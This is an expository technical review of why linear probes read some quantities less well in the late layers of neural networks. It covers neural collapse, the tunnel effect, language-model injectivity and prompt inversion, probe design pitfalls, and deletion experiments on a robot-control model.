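The formula above follows from how much each layer stretches the class averages relative to other directions. The theorem assumes that the training inputs all have length close to 1 and lie nearly at right angles to each other, so the average of the n inputs in a class has length of about 1/√n. The network has to stretch this average by √n in total to produce a label vector of length 1. If all L layers stretch equally, each stretches the class directions by n^(1/(2L)), while it scales most other directions by ε. Since C compares squared distances, each layer multiplies it by the square of ε / n^(1/(2L)). With ten examples per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, that is about 0.06, so each layer cuts the relative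 within-class spread by a factor of about 16.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding:

- The classes are equally large, and the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples.
- The network fits every training label exactly, using the smallest overall matrix that can do so.
- Neighbouring layers share the stretching equally, and ε is small.

Wang and colleagues proved the conditions on the weights only for an idealised form of training on exactly perpendicular inputs, though the conditions held approximately in simulations with less tidy data. The theorem also covers only training examples, whereas researchers score probes on held-out ones.

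The pattern also appears in ReLU networks with 8 and 16 layers, where C fell at a roughly geometric rate. Wang and colleagues also trained two eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One had ReLU units throughout, and the other had only linear layers after the third. The deep layers of both compressed the classes in much the same way, presumably because the first few layers had already made the classes linearly separable.

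### What happens to a quantity that varies within a class

Suppose a latent quantity z, such as a chair's distance from the camera, varies among images of the same class. At some layer, the representation of an image might be

h = m + z·u + r

where m is the class average, z is measured from its own class average, u is the direction that encodes it, and r is everything else, uncorrelated with z. The variance that z contributes is Var(z)·‖u‖². This is part of the within-class spread and can't exceed it, so

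Var(z)·‖u‖² / between-class spread ≤ C

When C shrinks from layer to layer, the trace of z must also shrink relative to the distances between classes, regardless of what z is or whether an earlier layer used it.

If collapse were complete, the best a probe could do would be to predict the average z of each class, so its R² would equal the share of the variance in z that lies between classes. For example, people photograph cars from farther away than cups. If such differences made up a third of the variance in distance, R² would fall to about 0.33. For a quantity with the same distribution in every class, it would fall to 0.

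Unless the collapse is complete, late layers still encode z at a smaller scale, just as (a, 0.01b) still encodes b, and a probe may or may not be able to recover it.

### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) found a sharp division between early and late layers in image classifiers. The early layers, which the paper calls the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, add little accuracy and compress the representations. The tunnel starts at the first layer where a linear probe for the class reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, though the paper also reports a stricter threshold of 98%.

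For VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel starts at layer 7 of 19 by either threshold, so more than half of the network adds little to accuracy. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, accuracy fell only once the network was shorter than the original extractor. For ResNet-34, whose layers add their output to a running sum, the tunnel starts at layer 20 of 34 by the first threshold and layer 29 by the second.

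Inside the tunnel, the numerical rank of the representations drops to about the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues compute this rank by taking the covariance matrix of a layer's representations and counting the singular values that exceed a thousandth of the largest. These singular values are variances, so a direction is not counted if its standard deviation is below about 3% of the largest. In the toy network, (a, 0.01b) would have a numerical rank of 1, the same as (a). A drop in rank therefore shows that the other directions have become small relative to the largest, but they may still carry information.

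Linear probes on unfamiliar data gave the closest match to the late-layer fall. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset whose classes the networks had never seen. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank. Training the networks on CIFAR-100 and the probes on CIFAR-10 gave consistent results.

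These results fit the second view better than the first. The network wasn't trained to distinguish CIFAR-100 classes, so information about them can't have faded because the network had already used it. The probe presumably relies on textures and shapes that the network did use for its own classes, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the fall started at about layer 7 of VGG-19 for every unfamiliar dataset that Masarczyk and colleagues probed, which suggests that the starting layer depends on the network rather than the dataset.

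As predicted, the tunnel also started later when there were more classes. In a ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, a much larger dataset of the same kind as CIFAR-10, it started at layer 17 with all ten classes and at layer 9 with 30% of them. In VGG-19, the number of classes changed the starting layer by only a layer or so. Adding training images made no difference in VGG-19, where the tunnel started at the same layer for CINIC-10 as for CIFAR-10.

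The timing is harder to reconcile with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account, in which compression is a slow drift that begins once the network has learned the task. The rank of VGG-19's deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 weight updates and stayed low.

### Wider targets, weaker tunnels

All of these experiments used images of 32×32 pixels and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the conditions across 64 networks and trained 8,604 linear probes. Their main measure divides probe accuracy on unfamiliar data at the second-to-last layer by the accuracy at the best layer, so a score of 100% means no late-layer fall. Of the 64 networks, 39 kept less than 80% of their best accuracy, which counts as a strong tunnel, and four had practically no tunnel.

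Increasing the number of classes weakened the tunnel most. Harun and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes, and the fall in accuracy was much smaller with more classes. Adding images without adding classes had much less effect. Augmentation, or training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, raised the share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Higher-resolution images also helped, though less consistently. Greater depth strengthened the tunnel, with a network of 11 layers retaining 89% of its accuracy and a similar one of 17 layers retaining 69%.

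Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks pre-trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. These results led the researchers to a revised hypothesis, in which the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and, with enough diversity, takes up the whole network.

This fits the second view, because dividing images into finer classes leaves less variation within each class to compress. A classifier that has to tell 120 breeds of dog apart can't discard the shape of the ears. The effect of augmentation is less obvious. Flipping an image without changing its label trains the network to ignore the difference between left and right, so information about that difference should fade faster. Harun and colleagues probed only for the classes of unfamiliar images, so their result doesn't show what happened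 to position or orientation. Augmentation could well preserve information about class while removing information about position or orientation.

Large pre-trained transformers seem to follow a related pattern. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that the best layer to probe moves earlier as the new data differ more from the pre-training data. But many of these models, such as V-JEPA 2, train without a small set of classes for their representations to collapse onto. Neural collapse as defined for classifiers doesn't apply to them, so the second view can apply only as a looser claim that late layers tend to keep information that is useful for the prediction.

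### The same classes, more compression

How much a network compresses depends on more than the number of classes. It also depends on temperature, a setting that divides a classifier's scores for the classes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, as does starting training with small scores. In *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025), networks trained with a high temperature compressed far more than ordinary ones, although the data and the classes were the same.

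| Network and training data | Rank of the scores, default | Rank, small initial scores | Late fall on unfamiliar data, default | Late fall, small initial scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-100 | 99 | 42 | 6% | 52% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

The late fall here is the relative drop in probe accuracy from the best layer to the last.

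In the paper's explanation, a network that starts with nearly even probabilities can reduce its loss only by making its scores much larger. The scores can grow quickly if each layer's strongest direction lines up with that of the next, because the gains then multiply across layers. Only a few directions line up, and these soon become much larger than the rest, which makes the representations low-rank. Low-rank representations restrict the updates that later layers receive, so the collapse is hard to reverse.

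Neural collapse predicts a rank one less than the number of classes, which is 99 for 100 classes. A rank of 42 is therefore more compression than predicted. VGG-19 starts with smaller scores than the ResNets and is already collapsed at the default temperature, which may be why its tunnel is so long. The amount of late compression therefore depends partly on details of training that do not change the correct answers.

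### Rewarding removal, or not rewarding retention

A latent quantity could fade because keeping it raises the loss, or because keeping it doesn't affect the loss and something else lets it shrink. For a classifier, both explanations can apply to the same quantity, depending on where the network stores it.

The loss penalises variation within a class if that variation affects the scores. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so replacing the scores of all the examples in a class with their average never raises the average loss. If a chair's orientation makes the network less sure of some chairs than of others, reducing the influence of orientation can lower the loss. But variation along directions that the last layer's weights map to zero does not affect the loss. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, may still reduce it.

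The linear networks compress within-class variation almost entirely by amplifying the differences between classes, rather than by learning to suppress the variation itself. Wang and colleagues note that, for exactly perpendicular inputs, training changes each weight matrix in only a small set of directions, at most twice the number of classes. All other directions keep the scale they had before training, which is where ε comes from. Starting with larger weights would therefore slow the compression in such a network.

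SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020 to train image networks without labels, uses a loss that does reward removing information. It randomly changes the crop and colours of each photograph to make two copies, then trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and other photographs different ones. Any trace of how a copy was altered makes the two vectors less similar. SimCLR applies this loss after a small additional network called the projection head, which researchers discard after training.

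Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which transformation had been applied to an image, and these were less accurate on the output of SimCLR's projection head than on the representation before it. The information therefore fades in the last few layers before the loss, as the second view predicts. But SimCLR explicitly trains the network to be invariant to these transformations, while an ordinary classifier isn't explicitly trained to ignore the direction a chair faces. The result shows that late layers can remove a quantity when the training objective calls for invariance to it, but doesn't show that they do so otherwise.

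Projection heads also help separate the effects of loss and depth. Wang and colleagues added heads of one to five layers to a ResNet-18 and found that the features before the head were less collapsed and transferred better to new tasks. *Unpacking Softmax* notes, citing earlier work, that removing the head in SimCLR makes the representation collapse into fewer directions. So the same layer can keep or lose its variety depending on whether there are other layers between it and the loss.

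## Third view: the information survives in a form a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe's score can fall even if the layer has lost no information, as it did when the toy network turned (a, b) into (a, ab). According to the third view, many late-layer falls happen because the network re-encodes a quantity instead of discarding it. The strongest support for this view comes from a theorem about language models.

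### A proof that language models keep the whole prompt

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a language model almost surely gives every prompt its own representation. A map with this property, where different inputs always produce different outputs, is injective. The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama, in which a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. It rests on four assumptions:

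- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Softmax, standard layer normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify. ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero.
- The initial weights are a random draw from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

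Under these assumptions, any two different prompts have different representations at the last token of the final layer, with probability 1. The assumption that activation functions are analytic is realistic, since it holds for all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed.

The proof starts with two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's weights θ:

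D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Because every component is analytic, D is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. So we only need to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different representations. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can choose weights that pass the last token's embedding through the network. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can copy the token at that position to the last position. So D isn't zero everywhere, and randomly drawn weights have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same representation. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

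Training almost surely doesn't move the weights to a point where two prompts collide, meaning that they have the same representation. One step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is locally invertible except on a set with no volume. It can therefore stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region onto the thin set where prompts collide. This holds even if merging two prompts would lower the loss. Training might then bring their representations closer and closer, but they would almost surely never become equal.

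Comparing layers requires the result to hold at every layer. If two prompts have different representations at the end of the network, their full sets of token representations must also differ at every earlier layer, because the final representations are computed from those sets. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) treats the last token at each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts shares a last-token representation whatever the weights are, or such collisions almost never occur. The paper also extends the argument to Adam, the variant of gradient descent used to train most language models, but not to the common practice of clipping large gradients.

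### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They compared the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.129 apart in the middle layer and 0.620 apart in the final one, against a collision threshold of one millionth. Representations also grow longer with depth, so the larger final gap doesn't mean that late layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss divided the gaps by the representations' average length, the gaps stayed roughly level.

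In another test, more relevant to late layers, they took 10,000 different Wikipedia passages and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next word was always "dog". If the final layer held only the predicted word, the 10,000 representations would have been identical, but in Llama-3.1-8B even the closest two were 6.2 apart. The models' probabilities for other words presumably differed slightly from passage to passage. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to these probabilities, showing that a model's full output distribution also almost surely identifies the prompt.

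Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers a prompt from the representations of all its tokens at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first representation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It uses a gradient to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

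These results are a weaker test of the theorem than they may seem. At each step, SIPIT already has the earlier tokens, so it only needs the representation to identify which of about 50,000 tokens came next. The theorem implies that the last token's representation alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector.

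In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method adjusts a continuous vector by gradient descent until it reproduces the target representation, then picks a real token close to that vector. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

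Most of the failures involved common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie so close together that a small error leads to the wrong word. Names, digits and technical terms rarely caused failures. SIPIT recovered all of the first 100 prompts from the same test set, so the representations contained the missing words and the gradient search had failed to find them.

### What follows for a falling probe score

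Suppose the prompt determines a latent quantity, so that z = g(s) for some function g. If the representation h determines the prompt, it also determines z, and

I(z; h) = H(z)

at every layer. If the prompt gives only partial evidence about z, then h contains exactly as much Shannon information about z as the prompt does. In neither case can the information fall with depth.

For example, the probe for unanswerable questions in Qwen-7B scored lower at the final layer than at the middle layers. Qwen-7B is a decoder-only model, so if the probe reads the last token, the theorem rules out lost Shannon information as the cause of the drop. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude more generally that when a probe fails on such a model, "it is not because the information is missing".

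This also limits how the other explanations can apply to language models. A late layer can't strictly delete an intermediate result, though it can make the result very hard to read. Compression can make representations cluster more tightly, but it can't shrink the clusters to points. Nikolaou and colleagues make a similar objection to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account of learning as the loss of information about the input.

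But this is a weak sense of presence. If a prompt contains two 30-digit numbers, it determines their product, so every layer's representation of the last token determines the product too, even if the model can't multiply. A decoder could reconstruct the text and do the multiplication itself. The theorem also holds for networks with random weights, so it can't explain why a quantity is less readable in the last layers than in the middle ones. It implies only that the explanation must lie in the form of the representation.

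### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A representation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes up to 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than values one vector can take, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Some different prompts must produce the same vector, although most of them would be random strings of tokens.

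On ordinary text, collisions appear only after severe rounding. Von Strauss found none in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but that is a milder test because the activations can still take many more values.

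Two representations can also be distinct but too close for any practical decoder to tell apart. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were pieces of code that differed only by a few blank lines at the end. Von Strauss measured how far the last layer's representation moves per changed token. In the 1% of pairs where it moved least, this distance shrank as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models.

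Noise can make SIPIT fail when representations are close together. The method is certain to work only if the noise moves each representation by less than half the distance to the nearest alternative. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of prompts from clean GPT-2 representations, but none after adding noise that was strongest in the coordinates with the least influence on the prediction. But none of the 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise Bell tested hid the prompt even moderately well while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate.

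The guarantee also doesn't extend to most of the networks behind the evidence for removal and compression. With ReLU, different inputs can produce the same output. For example, a unit that outputs max(0, wx + v) gives zero for both x = 1 and x = 2 whenever w and v are both negative. If each weight is independently as likely to be negative as positive, both outputs are zero at least a quarter of the time, so collisions no longer have probability zero. A transformer with ReLU units can still carry the input past them in its running sum. VGG-16 has no such route and also uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block. Much of the image may still survive, since *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) cites several studies that reconstructed pictures from the intermediate layers of convolutional networks.

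Transformers for images and video fall outside the proof for other reasons. The proof assumes that tokens attend only to earlier ones, but in V-JEPA 2 every patch can attend to every other. Nikolaou and colleagues list vision transformers as an open problem. The proof also covers only inputs that come from the vocabulary, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary input vectors.

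### Nonlinear mixing

The toy representation (a, ab) has a close counterpart in the model that plays Othello. Li and colleagues found in 2022 that linear probes did poorly at reading whether a square's piece was black or white, while nonlinear probes did well. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got linear probes to work by training them to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Let a be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let b be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. Then ab is +1 when the piece belongs to the player about to move. The network encodes ab linearly, but a linear probe for b does poorly.

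The way researchers write down a quantity can have the same effect. Suppose a layer encodes a direction θ as cos θ and sin θ, which together determine it. A linear probe for the angle itself, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, has to predict a value that jumps when the direction passes 180 degrees. For evenly spread directions, the best linear prediction is 2 sin θ (in radians), and its R² is 6/π², or about 0.61. If an earlier layer encoded the angle itself, R² would fall from 1 to 0.61 without any loss of information. Probing for cos θ and sin θ instead avoids the problem.

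### Small scale

A quantity can also stay perfectly linear but shrink. Let b be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose a layer holds it only as the number εb. A ridge probe multiplies this number by a weight w. Dividing the ridge objective by the number of training inputs, and writing λ for the penalty after that division, gives

(1 − wε)² + λw²

because b² is always 1. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

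w = ε / (ε² + λ)

The prediction is then ε²/(ε² + λ) times b, which leaves an error of λ/(ε² + λ) times b. Since the variance of b is 1,

R² = 1 − (λ / (ε² + λ))²

With λ = 0.01, the results are:

| Scale ε | Weight w | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

At the smallest scale, the probe would need a weight of 100 to recover b, but the penalty keeps the weight below 1. Its predictions are about +0.01 and −0.01, so they always have the right sign. The share of correct signs is therefore perfect in all three rows, even though R² falls sharply.

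Whether the trace of b counts as small depends on how the researcher scales the data. Representations in language models usually grow with depth. Suppose the trace of b stays the same size while everything else grows. If the probe is trained on the raw representations, a fixed penalty affects b equally at every layer. If the researcher first rescales each layer to the same overall size, the trace of b shrinks with depth, and its R² falls. Choosing the penalty separately for each layer, by testing several values on held-out data, removes much of this effect.

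Even an unpenalised probe can recover a small signal poorly. If the layer holds only εb + q, where q is unrelated to b and has variance σ², the best R² is ε²/(ε² + σ²). If another unit also carries q, the probe can subtract it, but it has to learn the weights from limited examples, and small errors in those weights matter more when ε is small. Later layers of a transformer may cause this interference by adding large new values to the running sum.

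### Token position and averaging

In a transformer, a quantity can become readable at one token while becoming less readable at another. In the regression experiment with Φ(x), for instance, the accuracy of a probe applied only to the x tokens would fall, even though the network had copied Φ(x) to the y tokens, where it was needed for the regression.

When attention in a decoder-only model copies information to later tokens, it doesn't remove that information from the source token. The theorem applies to every prefix of a prompt, so a token's representation should still determine all the text up to that token. But the quantity may no longer be linearly readable from that representation in later layers. Probing every position, not just the one where the quantity first appears, would show whether it has become linearly readable elsewhere.

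Researchers who study images and video often average over all positions before probing, as Joseph and colleagues did with most of their probes. If one patch holds b and another holds −b in the same coordinate, the two cancel in the average. Averaging can also weaken a quantity without cancelling it. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches has 196 of them. If one patch holds b and the rest hold zero, the average is b/196, and the ridge probe with λ = 0.01 has an R² of about 0.005.

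Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, rendered cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, passed them through the image transformer DINOv3, and probed the final block for each figure's position. They trained separate probes on the patch average and on the CLS token, an extra token that the network uses to summarise the image. For the people, R² was higher on the CLS token (0.89) than on the patch average (0.77), but for the smaller animals it was slightly lower (0.87 against 0.91). If a network gradually shifts information between its patches and its CLS token, a probe on one could show a fall in accuracy that a probe on the other would not.

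### Linear against nonlinear probes

One test for re-encoding is to train a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, on each layer. If the linear score falls with depth and the nonlinear score stays high, the information is still there but has changed form. If both fall, the quantity may be gone, or it may have taken a form that even the flexible probe can't learn from the available examples, so the nonlinear score is only a lower bound on what the layer contains.

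Critics of this test object that a strong probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and outputs their product. At a layer that holds the two digits but not yet their product, a nonlinear probe could learn to multiply them, which would make it look as if the layer already held the product. Injectivity strengthens the objection, because a powerful enough probe on the last layer of a language model could reconstruct the prompt and run the first half of the model again. Its accuracy curve would be flat at the best layer's level for every quantity, so the curve would not show what the late layers do.

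Hewitt and Liang designed their check with random labels, which they called control tasks, to address this problem in 2019. Each word in the vocabulary had one random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task without being flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels. On ELMo, an early language model, linear and nonlinear probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the nonlinear probes were much less selective.

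They also found that accuracy for parts of speech was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second, but that probes on the second layer were considerably more selective. Individual words are probably easier to recognise at the first layer, so a probe there can memorise each word's usual part of speech. If so, a small fall in accuracy at late layers may mean that the probe can no longer memorise words as easily, while the layer represents the property at least as well as before.

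Control tasks don't fully answer the objection, because they detect probes that memorise labels but not probes that compute the quantity themselves. The probe that recovers b from (a, ab) needs one multiplication and no memorised labels, so it would pass the check whether or not the network computes b. Control tasks also need items that repeat between the training and test data, as words do. If every test input is a new image or video clip with its own random label, no probe can beat chance on the control task, so selectivity adds nothing to ordinary held-out accuracy.

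### Random features and linear probes

Many researchers prefer linear probes because they seem too simple to do much computation themselves. Kutluozen and colleagues show that a wide layer can do this computation for the probe, even if the layer has learned nothing. A layer with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these random features, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function of the input, including the latent quantity. They prove that the number of features needed for a given accuracy is finite and grows in proportion to the number of latent quantities.

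Kutluozen and colleagues simulated two latent numbers passing through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small ReLU network. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the layer had about 100 units. The probe's results could not be used to tell this network from one trained to report the two numbers.

They therefore also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the layer's activations from the latent quantities. The reverse R² is the share of the layer's total variance that a linear function of those quantities explains. If a layer holds b in one unit and unrelated numbers of equal variance in 99 others, the ordinary R² for b is 1 and the reverse R² is 0.01. In the simulation, with 1,024 units, the ordinary R² was 1.00 for every network. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for the trained one, and 0.99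 for one trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

As in the ridge result, reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalising large weights makes the network encode its target at a larger scale. In an ordinary classifier, such a penalty would favour a large-scale encoding of the label in the last layer, but not of other quantities, such as the direction a chair faces.

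DINOv3 lies between these extremes. On the CLS token, the ordinary R² for the figures' positions was 0.88, while the reverse R² was 0.18. A quantity can also become easier to read while taking up less of the representation. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the ordinary R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

The same experiments show how much a ridge penalty can distort a comparison. With a fixed penalty, the R² for a randomly initialised DINOv3 was 0.33. Its activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of the trained network, so the penalty affected them much more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty on held-out data, the random network's R² doubled to 0.66, while the trained network's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The fixed penalty had therefore caused more than half of the apparent gap between the two networks.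 A curve of probe accuracy across layers could be wrong by a similar amount if it uses one fixed penalty and the layers' activations differ greatly in scale.

Kutluozen and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a layer encodes a quantity linearly but a linear probe misses it. This can happen in superposition, where a layer encodes more quantities than it has dimensions. Three quantities in a two-dimensional layer can't all have perpendicular directions, so a probe for one also picks up some of the others. If only a few quantities are active at a time, a nonlinear decoder can identify them.

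Most of these results concern the final block of each network, so they don't track a fall across the late layers. They do suggest a way to test for shrinking. If a quantity's reverse R² drops in the late layers but a linear probe with a well-chosen penalty can still read it, the quantity has become small relative to the rest of the representation but is still encoded linearly.

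## Fourth view: late transformer layers specialise in the output and interfere with the rest

On the fourth view, a quantity that the middle layers write to a transformer's residual stream can remain there through the last layer but become hard for a probe to read, because the late layers add a lot of new content that is used only to produce the output.

### How a running sum can hide what it holds

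Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP, a small feedforward network, processes each token separately. If x is the vector a token starts with, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer i at that token, the representation after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = x + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

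A language model multiplies its final residual stream by a matrix to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training therefore favours late modules that add large vectors in the directions that affect these scores. The stream has a limited number of dimensions, so these vectors may overlap with directions that encode other quantities. The loss does not penalise this overlap if the output no longer depends on those quantities.

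Suppose one coordinate of the stream holds b, which is +1 or −1, and a late MLP adds an unrelated number q with a variance of 9. The best linear prediction of b from that coordinate then has an R² of only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, because q mostly masks b. If the MLP added −b instead, the coordinate would be zero and b would be gone, as the first view proposes. Deleting the MLP's output restores b in both cases, so a deletion experiment can identify the module that lowered probe accuracy but can't show whether the module masked b or cancelled it.

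### One model before and after robot training

*From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) reports the best experiment of this kind. It compares Molmo2-ER, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a robot-control model trained from Molmo2-ER's weights. Both have the same 36-layer structure, so a difference at any layer comes from the robot training.

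That training had three stages. The model first learned to predict robot movements written as tokens, alongside ordinary image and text data. Its developers then froze it and trained an added network, the action expert, to produce continuous movements from information at every layer of the frozen model. Finally, they trained the whole system on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks.

Hackett and colleagues probed both models for depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the image. They took their target values from Depth-Anything-3, a network that estimates depth from a single picture. They trained a separate probe on the image tokens at each layer and tested it on robot runs left out of the training. The score is

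d₁ = share of pixels for which max(d̂/d, d/d̂) < 1.25

where d̂ is the probe's depth and d is the target. A point 2 metres away counts as correct if the probe puts it between 1.6 and 2.5 metres. Before scoring, they rescaled and shifted each predicted depth map to fit the target as well as possible, so d₁ measures the layout of the scene rather than absolute distances.

The probe is a nonlinear image-decoding network with 41.8 million parameters, so a mildly nonlinear encoding of depth would not be enough to lower its score. Linear ridge probes gave similar curves within each model, but with lower scores.

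In the vision-language model, d₁ was 0.712 at the first layer, fell to 0.663 at layer 8 (counting from 0), and rose to 0.752 at the final layer. It was lower in the robot model at every layer, with the smallest gap, 0.040, at layer 20. Between layers 28 and 35, d₁ rose by 0.040 in the vision-language model and fell by 0.123 in the robot model, to 0.506.

The gap was already 0.083 at layer 28. It grew to 0.246 by the final layer because accuracy rose by 0.040 in one model and fell by 0.123 in the other. Interference from the last layers can't explain the initial 0.083, because the robot model was already behind at the first layer.

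### Deleting late outputs

To find the source of the fall, Hackett and colleagues set one type of module's output to zero in three consecutive layers, then trained a new probe on the final layer. They did this for attention and for MLPs, in both models, at twelve positions that together cover all 36 layers. Deleting outputs in the last three layers gave these final-layer scores:

| Model | Nothing deleted | MLP outputs deleted | Attention outputs deleted |
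|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.537 |
| Vision-language | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.749 |

Deleting the last three MLP outputs raised the robot model's score by 0.078, which is about 63% of the late fall but less than a third of the gap between the models. Deleting the MLP outputs of layers 30 to 32 raised it by 0.050, and deleting MLP outputs from earlier layers never raised it by more than 0.036. Deleting attention outputs had a small effect that varied little with the layers chosen and was largest, at 0.033, for layers 15 to 17. In the vision-language model, no deletion raised the score by more than 0.015.

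Part of this recovery is expected, because deleting the last three MLP outputs leaves only the stream after layer 32 plus three attention outputs. The probe scored 0.576 at layer 32 and 0.584 at the final layer after the deletion. The experiment also shows that the late MLPs cause most of the drop in accuracy. Adding only their outputs lowers the score to 0.537, while adding only the late attention outputs leaves depth about as readable as it was at layer 32.

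The evidence comes from one pair of models on one set of robot tasks, with a single random seed for each deletion probe. Scores at neighbouring layers of the robot model can differ by as much as 0.063 without any deletion, so the attention result of 0.031 could easily be noise. The case for the MLPs rests on a pattern in which the gain appears in one type of module, grows towards the output, and is missing from the vision-language model. Hackett and colleagues do not claim that the deletions improve the robot's behaviour.

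Specialisation in the output is also unexpected at the image tokens, because nothing uses what the last layer adds there. The model produces its text at later positions, and the action expert uses vectors that each layer computes before adding its own outputs. However, each layer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so training may have shaped the late MLPs for the positions where the output forms, and the loss of depth information at the image tokens may be a side effect.

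### Depth in the MLP outputs

Hackett and colleagues also summed the MLP outputs, without the starting vector or the attention outputs, and probed that sum. In the vision-language model, depth was easier to read from the MLP sum (0.80 to 0.84) than from the full stream (0.66 to 0.75), and the two converged only in the last layers. They suggest that the image tokens start as very large vectors whose unrelated variation masks the depth signal. If so, interference can also occur in early layers, and in this model it was worst there.

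In the robot model, the score for the MLP sum fell from about 0.68 to 0.38 over the final layers, ending below the score for the stream. A ridge probe on the same sum went from explaining most of the variance in depth to explaining about 3%.

The sizes of the vectors make covering plausible. Through the first two thirds of the network, the stream is 100 to 1,000 times as long as any single MLP output, but in the last layers it is only a little over 10 times as long. A late MLP output can therefore change the stream much more than an early one. But a large output could also cancel depth. It would help to distinguish covering from cancelling if we checked whether the late outputs point against the directions that encode depth in the earlier sum.

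*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* reports a similar fall in a second robot-control model but does not identify the module. Its progress probe collapsed at the last of 18 layers. The paper also measured how much the probe's output changed when the instruction named a different target object. That change was about 0.30 through the middle and deep layers, and it also collapsed at the last layer, even though progress on the assigned task is relevant to what the robot should do next.

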